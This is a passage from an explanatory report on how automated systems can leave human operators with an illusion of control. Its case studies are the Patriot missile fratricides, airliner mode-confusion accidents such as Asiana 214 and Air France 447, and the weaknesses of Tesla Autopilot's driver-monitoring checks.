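The Tornado's crew had a problem much like the one at Three Mile Island: their switches showed what they had asked the identification equipment to do rather than whether it was working. The navigator had checked that the switches were in the right position, but the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The inquiry's reviewing officer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, and a check after take-off in which an outside controller confirms that the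 aircraft replies.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing while they took a second look at each target. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

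The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it. One of his controls stopped the system from firing, but releasing it had an effect he did not intend. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and attributes it to hindsight. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

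Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot had seemed successful in automatic mode, the Army reduced the crews' training and experience, and much of the remaining training was rote drills. He recommends that crews practise on hard cases and learn from experience when to trust the system, which takes longer than certifying that they can follow a procedure.

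Hawley is less hopeful about the operator's role. He thinks it is largely unreasonable to expect even a trained crew to watch for hours and then intervene correctly within a minute. US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but he found that officials considered this requirement met with little more than a person at the console. Steering-wheel checks in cars and permission prompts from AI agents can also leave someone in charge in name only. Hawley does not conclude that the Army should abandon automatic mode, since operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up if many ballistic missiles arrived at once.

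Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, and two incidents are too few to show how often such errors occur. But the British inquiry reached the same conclusion about training. Hawley also reports that similar errors occurred in later tests when events departed from the script, even after the Army had added lessons on questioning the system's classifications.

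It is debatable how much an army can change the oversight of a weapon after buying it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time of purchase. Patriot's automatic mode supports this argument, because it gives operators few points at which they can influence a decision. But the crew's training, the missing radio equipment and the order about launchers were not part of the weapon's design. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

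### Letting people adjust an algorithm

A small amount of control can also have real benefits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast outcomes such as students' scores on a standardised test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants were considerably more likely to use a good but imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. As a result, their own forecasts were more accurate, and they were also more satisfied with the process.

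About as many people chose the algorithm when they could adjust its result slightly as when they could adjust it more. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the result but did not particularly need more.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can reduce a group's average error even if the adjustments make those forecasts less accurate. In an invented example, the algorithm's forecasts are wrong by 10 points on average, and people's own forecasts by 14. If people cannot adjust the algorithm's forecasts, 30% of them use it, and the group's average error is 12.8 points (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 14). If they can, 75% use it, but their changes raise its error to 11. The group's average error is then about 11.8 points (0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 14). With 75% using the algorithm, allowing adjustments reduces the group's error as long as they add less than 2.4 points to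 the algorithm's error.

Letting people make small adjustments to a forecast makes sense when many small errors matter more than a rare large one. In oversight, the rare large error often matters more. An operator who can change a forecast by at most five points can do very little about a 40-point error. People also like a narrow adjustment range about as much as a wide one, so her satisfaction with the range doesn't show that it is wide enough for a serious failure.

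The result also differs from the claim that choice by itself makes people expect to win, which *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* largely refutes. Dietvorst's participants did not have to misjudge anything, because their adjustments changed the forecasts and they knew how large those adjustments could be.

### When is a reassuring control acceptable?

The case for reassuring controls is that they make people more comfortable and more willing to use systems that serve them well. A fake crossing button does a pedestrian almost no harm. Some people may even want the deception. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of participants would accept a placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. They also imagine a user with an eating disorder who keeps asking a platform for more dieting videos. The platform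 might ignore the request, and the user might later approve of that decision.

They still think placebo settings on social media are rarely ethical. Users want different things from a feed, so a designer cannot assume that the same deception will suit everyone, and people who discover it may stop trusting settings that do work. The effect in their own experiment was only a fraction of a point, which also weakens the practical case for risking that trust.

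People may also take more risks when they feel in control. Hsu and colleagues cite a study in which people shared more information when they had finer control over who could see it. Sharing more is reasonable if the settings work, but Facebook once offered a "Friends Only" setting and still passed the data to apps that those friends used. The setting left anyone who shared more because of it worse off.

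Users may not prefer the controls that help them most. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested changes to the TikTok feed that might strengthen users' sense of agency. Participants most liked the version that divided the feed into pages, but its measured effects were subtler than those of another change.

The case against placebo controls is much stronger for operators than for pedestrians. An operator who presses a stop button that does nothing loses seconds in which she could have cut the power, and she may stop trying because she thinks she has succeeded. Even if she would rather have a comforting button than none, she cannot consent to the deception on behalf of others it could harm, such as passengers or the crew of another aircraft.

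A control that exists mainly to reassure can also mislead the people who assign responsibility. If a console has an abort button, a board of inquiry can ask why nobody pressed it, as the Army's board did after the loss of the F-18. The organisation can then hold the operator responsible for a decision she had neither the time nor the information to make.

Dietvorst's experiments suggest that designers can often win users' acceptance without deceiving them, because people liked a limited control whose limits they knew. Designers might honestly label a button by explaining that it requests a stop, that the machine takes eight seconds to respond, and that a separate light confirms when it has stopped. Some operators will find this less comforting than a plain "stop" button, but they will know to keep watching for those eight seconds and to try something else if the light does not come on.

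## Automated cockpits

Nearly every button in an airliner's cockpit works, but what a button does often depends on the automation's current state, or mode. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can press a button, see the aircraft respond, and still be wrong about what the aircraft will do next.

### What the automation does

The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold or change its heading, altitude and rate of climb. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets the engines' power. Pilots enter the route into the flight management system, a computer that can then direct the autopilot and autothrottle for most of the flight.

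The flight director calculates how far to raise or lower the nose and how far to bank the wings to meet the current target, and shows this as a pair of bars on the main flight display. It does not fly the aircraft itself, so a pilot flying by hand follows its guidance by keeping the aircraft symbol on the bars. On the same display, the mode annunciator shows the active modes as short labels, such as ALT for altitude or V/S for vertical speed.

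Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, use an arrival into New York to explain how pilots divide the work with cockpit automation. An airliner cruising at 39,000 feet has to cross a certain point at 16,000 feet. If it descends at 2,000 feet a minute, it needs 11.5 minutes, and at 5.5 nautical miles a minute it covers about 63 nautical miles in that time. With the vertical navigation function (VNAV), the flight management system does this calculation and starts the descent by itself. With a simpler function, flight level change, the pilot estimates when to start, dials in the altitude and speed, presses a button, and then has to check whether the estimate was good. Pilots may prefer the simpler function when they expect air traffic control to change the instructions, because reprogramming the computer takes work.

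An aircraft's speed depends on engine power and the angle of the nose, so the automation can control speed with either. In some modes, the autothrottle adjusts the power to hold the speed. In flight level change mode, the autothrottle normally sets high power for a climb or idle for a descent, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the pilot switches off the autopilot in this mode, the pilot also has to control the speed.

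### One input, several results

The flight level change button makes the aircraft descend if it is above the altitude the pilot has dialled in, and climb if it is below. On some Airbus aircraft, one knob sets a rate of descent in one mode and an angle of descent in another. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is a descent of about 880 feet a minute. A pilot who enters the same digits in the wrong mode could command 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast.

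Modes also change without any input from the pilot. As an aircraft approaches its selected altitude, for example, the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off and then to holding the altitude. The pilot usually wants these changes but has to keep track of them to know what the next input will do.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods made mode awareness a research subject in the 1990s. In their 1994 experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 through situations that earlier surveys and incident reports had identified as troublesome. The pilots could operate the flight management system in ordinary situations, but they had gaps in their understanding of it that could affect them in unusual situations when time was short. Sarter and Woods later argued that the typical error is different when automation changes its own modes. People fail to step in because they do not know that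 the mode has changed, whereas with simpler machines they do the wrong thing because they think the machine is in another mode.

Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for automated behaviour that the user did not expect. Casner and Schooler note that many studies and accident reports describe pilots who turned their attention to working out what the automation was doing. A surprised pilot at least knows that something is wrong, whereas a mode change that has not yet affected the flight path leaves the pilot feeling as much in control as before.

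### What pilots look at

In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an eye-tracking study of how pilots monitor the automation. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots used a full-mission simulator to fly a one-hour scenario that included difficult automation-related events. The researchers recorded what the pilots did and where they looked, and examined how well the pilots understood the automation.

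The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode displays. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. At other times they read a mode label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. A more conspicuous label might help pilots notice changes, but a pilot who does not know what the mode does would need better training or simpler automation.

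Giving priority to speed and altitude is a sensible strategy because they show whether the aircraft is doing the right thing in any mode. A pilot who watches them closely will catch most mode errors eventually, but later than one who reads the mode label, because the speed reveals a wrong mode only after it has started to drift. Near the ground, that delay may leave little time to respond. The scenario was also harder than most flights, so the results are better evidence of how pilots miss mode changes than of how often they miss them in airline service.

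As with head-up displays, where pilots look is only partial evidence of what they notice. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* notes that pilots can also be aware of information they have not looked at directly. It recommends supplementing eye tracking with other measures, such as what pilots report and how they use the controls. It also warns against using scan patterns to measure performance, because researchers have validated only a few of them, for a small set of readings on the main flight display.

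Airliners have two pilots, one flying and one monitoring, and accident reports often criticise the monitoring. Yet Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, found that most research had been on individuals in the flying role, and very little on crews or the monitoring pilot. He collected eye-tracking data from Boeing 737 crews to help fill the gap.

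Some researchers hope that the cockpit could use such data. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a model that used eye movements to identify which of two pilots was flying, with 97% accuracy. The most useful clues were how often and how long each person looked at the tracking task. In principle, an assistant could take over the radio when the flying pilot seemed overloaded. However, recognising which pilot is flying is much easier than recognising that a pilot has missed a mode change. The flying pilot has to look at the tracking task, whereas a pilot who has misunderstood a label may look at it in the same way as one who has understood it.

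### Where spare attention goes

Airlines and instructors hope that pilots will use the time automation saves to think ahead. To test this, Casner and Schooler had eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots fly the New York arrival in a simulator, each alongside a second pilot who was working with the experimenters. The eighteen pilots could use the automation as they liked. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether their thoughts were on the task at hand, on some other aspect of the flight such as planning ahead, or on something unrelated, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers in all.

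| Situation when asked | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation (VNAV) | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a required altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the requirements | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, but they were no more likely to think about things unrelated to the flight. Unrelated thoughts depended instead on whether the arrival was going well and whether the pilots had something to do. Of the 26 reports of such thoughts, 25 came when neither pilot was operating the automation.

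The result supports the case for automation, but the study has limits. Pilots thinking about the flight were not necessarily thinking ahead, and Casner and Schooler suspect that many were thinking about how to get the automation to do what they wanted. The study did not measure awareness, and even in the "less automation" condition the computer steered the aircraft along its route. Only 24 answers came from that condition, because pilots chose the higher level most of the time. They may have chosen it when they were already less busy. Pilots who knew that researchers were evaluating them during a busy arrival probably daydreamed less than they would on a long night flight.

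Daydreaming was associated with good performance in this study, probably because pilots saved it for quiet moments. It can still do harm when the job is to watch for events. In another study by the same two researchers, summarised by UC Santa Barbara, pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time when nothing interrupted them, and often missed events as a result. Interruptions such as radio calls kept the pilots occupied but could also make them miss events.

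Bainbridge worried that operators who only watch would lose their skills. Among airline pilots, the physical skills seem to last fairly well. In simulator tests, pilots could still mostly scan the instruments and fly by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance was related to how often their minds wandered while using the automation. A pilot can therefore be rightly confident about handling the aircraft but poorly prepared to work out what is wrong with it.

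Casner and Schooler mention a simple remedy. In one of Casner's earlier studies, even perfunctory conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going reversed the loss of awareness that navigation displays seemed to cause.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The official report is *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

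The aircraft was slightly high when it joined the final approach, about 14 nautical miles out. The crew accepted an instruction to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway, then mismanaged the descent and ended up well above the normal path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change. But the crew had already set the altitude for an abandoned landing, and the aircraft was below it, so the automation started a climb.

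The pilot flying reacted by switching off the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the new mode. Code7700's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* also describes the autothrottle as ending up in a mode that would not correct the problem.

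The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported that the pilots had inadvertently shut off the automatic throttle. The NTSB's phrase, "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", is more exact, because the autothrottle was still on but had stopped controlling airspeed. One of the pilots told investigators he had thought it would add power by itself before the aircraft became too slow. The 777 has a function that can do this, but it does not work when the autothrottle is in HOLD mode, as it was on this flight.

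The crew had to judge at 500 feet whether the approach was stable. At that height, the aircraft was close to the correct path and its speed had just fallen to the target of 137 knots. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive. The speed was still dropping quickly, and the engines were idling while the aircraft descended too fast. A pilot who checked only the current speed and path would have found nothing wrong. To see the danger, the crew had to project how both would change, which is the third of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

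At about 200 feet, the crew became aware that they were low and slow. An aircraft descending at 1,200 feet a minute falls from 500 feet to 200 in 15 seconds. The crew began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

The recorded data show the mode changes and the loss of speed. The evidence for the pilot's beliefs is less certain because it comes from what he said after the crash, but it fits what he did. The mode error was only part of the NTSB's probable cause, which also includes the mismanaged descent, the inadequate monitoring of speed and the delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors it identified include the complexity of the automation, inadequate explanations of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, and fatigue.

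The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* reported that the pilot was new to the 777 and anxious about landing by eye, because construction work had put some of the runway's landing aids out of service. Under that strain, he might have missed the falling speed in a simpler aircraft too, but he would have had less reason to think that the speed was being controlled automatically.

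### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The BEA, the French investigation authority, published its *Final Report* on the accident in 2012.

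The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were flying through an area of storms at 35,000 feet. By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected.

In the A330's normal control mode, called normal law, computers limit the pilot's inputs so that pulling back on the stick does not stall the aircraft. Without consistent speed data, the flight controls also switched to an alternate law that lacked this protection. The monitoring pilot read the change aloud, but the BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have fully grasped what it meant and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

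He took manual control and pulled the nose up sharply. At that altitude, an airliner can climb at several thousand feet a minute only by giving up speed. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop climbing. At 2:10:51, a continuous stall warning began. He applied full power and kept raising the nose, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall.

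The false speed readings were brief. The left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds, and about 15 seconds into the continuous stall warning, all three displayed speeds agreed at 185 knots. The pilot flying waited longer than necessary for a correct reading because his colleague, trying to help, had switched the source of his data. Later, the stall made the readings invalid again.

#### What the flight director bars did

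The flight director remained switched on throughout, but its bars vanished whenever the system rejected its data and returned when the data met its conditions again. The main appearances were as follows:

| Time | What the bars were trying to achieve | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruising altitude | The autopilot had just disconnected |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude | The pilot had already raised the nose |
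| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute | The aircraft was already climbing at about that rate |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The stall warning started four seconds after the bars returned |

The flight director had switched to vertical speed mode and was showing climb targets that were not part of any plan. It had probably taken the rate of climb at the moment of the switch as its new target. Only a small label showed the switch, and neither pilot called it out. The bars looked the same as when they had been guiding the pilot to hold his altitude.

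The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, so the investigators reconstructed it from other data. They are confident about when the bars were visible and which modes were active, but less sure of the bars' exact position in the earlier periods.

#### Did the pilot follow the bars?

The BEA thinks the bars probably influenced him. It suggests that he tried to follow them without realising the mode had changed, and may have thought they would keep him at his cruising level. When the stall warning sounded, the bars still indicated that he should keep the nose up, which may have made the warning seem false. This indication may also have matched a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees that he remembered from the procedure for a stall warning after take-off, where it would have been appropriate.

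These are hypotheses about what the pilot was thinking, and nothing recorded what he was looking at. The headline of AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) is stronger than the evidence supports. The flight director bars cannot have caused his first pull on the stick, because they were either commanding level flight or absent when he made it. When the bars returned in vertical speed mode, they at first commanded a lower nose, and he lowered it. During the stall warning, the aircraft's nose was on average slightly higher than the bars commanded. The stall might have been easier to recognise if the bars had stayed hidden, but there is no way to know whether he would then have recovered.

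The design is easier to criticise than the pilot's reaction to it. After the failure, the autopilot and autothrust stayed off until someone re-engaged them with a button, but the flight director bars came back by themselves. The BEA argues that their return made them more credible, because pilots would assume that any bars on the display were valid. The procedure for unreliable speed tells pilots to switch the flight director off for this reason, but this crew never started it. No crew in the earlier cruise incidents that the BEA studied had carried out the emergency version either, so a safeguard that depended on pilots remembering the procedure was weak.

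The stall warning was confusing too. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the stall had become so deep that the speed readings were invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

#### The other causes

The chain of events in the BEA's opening summary runs from the blocked probes through the wrong control inputs and the missed procedure to the failure to recognise the stall, and does not include the bars. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France already knew of the probes' weaknesses and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the accident. The European regulator had reviewed earlier cases of icing and decided not to make the change mandatory.

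Training had left the pilots poorly prepared. They had practised stalls in simulators at low altitude, with the warning expected and the response planned in advance. The cockpit also gave them little help in diagnosing the fault. The aircraft's computers had detected inconsistent speeds, but the central warning display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autothrust, and never named the speed problem itself. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. (Where a display does name the fault, operators in simulator tests have dealt with malfunctions faster and more accurately, especially when several occurred together.)

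The crew's organisation did not help either. The captain had not given them clear instructions for crossing the storms, and the less experienced co-pilot was nominally in charge. Each pilot had a sidestick, and in the dark neither could easily see what the other was doing with his.

The pilots of the two flights differed in how much control they felt they had. The Asiana crew believed almost to the end that their speed was under control. The Air France pilot said "I don't have control of the plane at all" about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He was right, but knowing this did not help him because he did not understand why he had lost control. He may have been more confident earlier, when he thought the aircraft could not stall and the bars seemed to support what he was doing.

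### Has cockpit automation made flying safer?

The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the Asiana crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. In the same statement, he said that "automation has made aviation safer" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014). Both can be true, but accident reports alone cannot show how large either effect is.

In an invented example, an older type of airliner has 30 accidents in 10 million flights. A more automated type has 10 accidents in the same number of flights, and six of those involve confusion about modes. The newer type has two thirds fewer accidents, but an investigator who reads only its accident reports may conclude that automation is the main danger, because mode confusion played a part in 60% of them. If engineers could remove the mode confusion and keep everything else, the number of accidents might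 fall from 10 to four, whereas removing the automation might raise it back to 30.

If automation prevents most accidents of other kinds, the accidents it helps to cause will make up a larger share of those that remain. Accident reports also leave out uneventful flights on which automation helped, such as when the autopilot held altitude while a tired crew dealt with something else.

The Air France 447 crash was an unusual outcome of a more common fault, the loss of speed readings in cruise. The BEA found that other crews who had experienced this fault also tended to dismiss the stall warning, but their flights continued safely when speed, nose angle and power stayed roughly as they were before it. Estimating the risk would require counting these safe outcomes as well as the accident.

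A falling accident rate could have causes other than automation. Newer airliners also have better engines and terrain warnings, and airlines have changed how they train crews. A fair estimate of automation's effect would have to compare similar flights with more and less automation, but few airlines operate aircraft that differ only in this way. Hart's statement is an experienced official's judgement rather than the result of such a comparison.

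The evidence on workload is more direct, because researchers can have pilots fly the same route with different equipment. Casner and Schooler cite several studies in which automation reduced workload and freed up time, at least in some phases of flight. Less work can make a busy approach safer, although pilots may complain that automation turns them into "button pushers", as Berberian and colleagues note. The safety benefit is smaller if pilots miss a mode change, since working out what the automation is doing can take up the time it saved.

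## Partly automated cars

A driver whose car steers itself has much the same job as a pilot using autopilot, but usually has less training, no co-pilot and little time to recover from a mistake. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road, know the system's limits and be ready to take over at any moment. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Level 2 is the highest level that American consumers can buy, apart from one Mercedes system.

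The driver's controls work, since the car responds when she brakes or steers. The condition for actual control most at risk is that she notices when she needs to intervene.

A screen shows the lanes and vehicles that the car has detected, which reassures the driver that the car is working properly. The car also checks that she has a hand on the wheel, which reassures other people that she is supervising it.

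### What the wheel check measures

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) explains how Autopilot's steering-wheel check worked in 2018.

A hand on the wheel usually turns it slightly, and the car measured this turning force, or torque. The car restarted a timer when it detected enough torque or when the driver used the turn signal or a button on the wheel. When the timer ran out, a light flashed on the instrument panel with a request to apply light force to the wheel. A sound followed 15 seconds later, and a second one 10 seconds after that. If the driver did nothing for another five seconds, the car sounded a continuous chime, switched on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane.

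The timer's length depended on the conditions. It was three minutes when the car was following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 mph. At 65 mph, a car travels more than three miles in that time. A driver who nudged the wheel for two seconds every two minutes would never have seen a warning, even though her hands were off the wheel 98% of the time.

Torque is also a poor sign of attention while the hands are on the wheel. The check may not register an attentive driver's light touch, and a driver looking at a phone can pass it if her other hand is heavy enough. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck in Culver City, California. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision*, the driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel while staying in contact with the wheel, his hand resting on his knee. The Drive's *Tesla nearing recall for Autopilot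 as feds escalate investigation* describes 11 crashes in which the data indicated hands on the wheel, but the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash.

By 2020, Tesla had shortened the three-minute timer to 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. But the NTSB cites a finding that in most crashes the driver has less than three seconds to detect the danger and react, so a wheel check can rarely warn of a particular crash in time. It can only encourage drivers to stay attentive, and they can satisfy it by touching the wheel even when they aren't paying attention.

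### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, a 38-year-old software engineer on his way to work. The barrier stood where an exit lane split off to the left, behind a widening triangle of pavement that was not meant for traffic. The car's stored data show what happened:

| Time before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
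|---|---|---|
| 5.9 seconds | Autosteer turned left, towards the triangle | No torque on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds | With no vehicle detected ahead, the car sped up from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 | No torque on the wheel |
| Impact | It hit the barrier's damaged crash cushion at 71 mph | No braking or steering |

Neither the collision warning nor the automatic brakes activated, because Tesla had not designed them to detect this kind of obstacle. A screen that drew only what those systems detected would not have shown the obstacle either.

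Autopilot had been on for nearly 19 minutes. Early on, the car gave two visual alerts about the driver's hands, one of which was followed by a sound. It gave none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. In the final minute, the car detected no torque on the wheel 43% of the time, or about 26 seconds in total, far too short a time for a three-minute timer to expire.

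The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. The game was in the foreground when the car crashed, and the phone had been using data at a rate typical of online play. The logs cannot show whether he was holding the phone, so the NTSB calls the distraction only likely.

He knew about the danger at this junction. Four days before the crash, he had written to a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Investigators found two earlier drives on which Autosteer had turned left, apparently at the same place, and he had corrected it within two seconds. Both times he noticed the error, understood it, and had a control that worked. On the day of the crash he had nearly six seconds to act, but he most likely never noticed the error. Seeing the system fail before had not been enough to keep him watching. His two successful corrections may even have made him more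 confident that he would catch the next error, though nobody can know.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that Autopilot steered the car into the triangle because of the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also found that ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed by making it easier for him to become complacent. Another car had crushed the crash cushion 11 days earlier, and the highway patrol had not reported the damage. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

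There is a strong case that the wheel check is poorly designed, but whether it helped cause this crash is a matter of judgement. To prevent the crash, a better monitor would have had to interrupt the driver in the last six seconds or change his habits on earlier drives. The NTSB found inattentive drivers in all four Autopilot crashes it had investigated by then.

### The regulator's findings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examined many more crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956, of which it set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

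| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The car's front hit something, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the collision | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

The last group involved a mode error. On these cars, turning the wheel far enough cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on. The car kept up its speed with nobody steering, much as the Asiana crew's autothrottle stayed on without controlling their speed.

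NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers confidence because it did so much and was so easy to switch on, while its "weak driver engagement system" did too little to keep them attentive. It said this led to a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. This is a large-scale example of what this report calls an illusion of control. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* adds that in 78 crashes the drivers had at least five seconds to react but neither braked nor steered.

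These counts are good evidence that drivers were failing to supervise but, like aviation accident reports, they cannot show whether the automation made travel safer or more dangerous overall.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update, although it disagreed with the regulator's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*. The update enlarged the alerts on some models, made the attention checks stricter in certain situations and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a setting that cancels both cruise control and Autosteer when the driver turns the wheel, so the car slows noticeably and she can tell that she has to steer.

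NHTSA soon doubted that this was enough. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, including all three types of crash. The new setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. In a test with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

No one can tell from twenty crashes whether the update helped without knowing how far the updated cars had driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage. By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about the update's effectiveness.

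### Do cameras monitor drivers better?

Some cars use a camera to watch the driver. The NTSB describes an early example, the 2018 Cadillac CT6, in which a small camera on the steering column tracked the position of the driver's head with infrared light. Each method measures something closer to attention than the last, but a driver can pass any of them without paying attention:

| Method | What it measures | A driver who can pass it |
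|---|---|---|
| Torque sensing | Force on the wheel | One hand on the wheel, eyes on a phone |
| Head-tracking camera | Where the head points | Head facing forward, eyes lowered |
| Eye-tracking camera | Where the eyes point | Eyes on the road, thoughts elsewhere |

A camera's main advantage is speed, since it can detect within a second or two that a driver has looked away. A system that relies on steering torque can't prompt that quickly without bothering careful drivers, who may have no reason to turn the wheel for some time on a straight road. The NTSB cites a 2015 NHTSA study in which drivers were more attentive when the car prompted them after two seconds of disengagement rather than seven. This supports quick prompts but does not establish that cameras prevent crashes.

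More recent evidence is mostly indirect. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The congressman asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when drivers cover the cabin camera or wear sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. The videos suggest that monitoring still fails for some drivers, but they don't show how often it fails or whether those cars were using a camera to monitor the driver.

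In April 2026, Claims Journal ran the headline "Hands-Free Driving Systems Do Not Improve Safety, NTSB Says". Hands-free systems cannot rely on steering-wheel torque to monitor the driver, so this is evidence against assuming that a driver-facing camera makes partial automation safer than ordinary driving. It does not show whether a camera makes a given system safer than a wheel check would. Finding out would require comparing similar cars on similar roads, and counting long glances away from the road as well as crashes per mile. Good evidence of this kind is still scarce.

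Redactions limit what outsiders can learn from federal crash filings. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes filings that report Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, as engaged in three more fatal crashes.

### Showing drivers what the car detects

A picture of what the car has detected might help a driver notice the car's mistakes. Colley, Eder and colleagues tested this idea in two online studies, reported in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (2021). They used semantic segmentation, in which software assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as vehicle or pedestrian, and coloured the objects by category.

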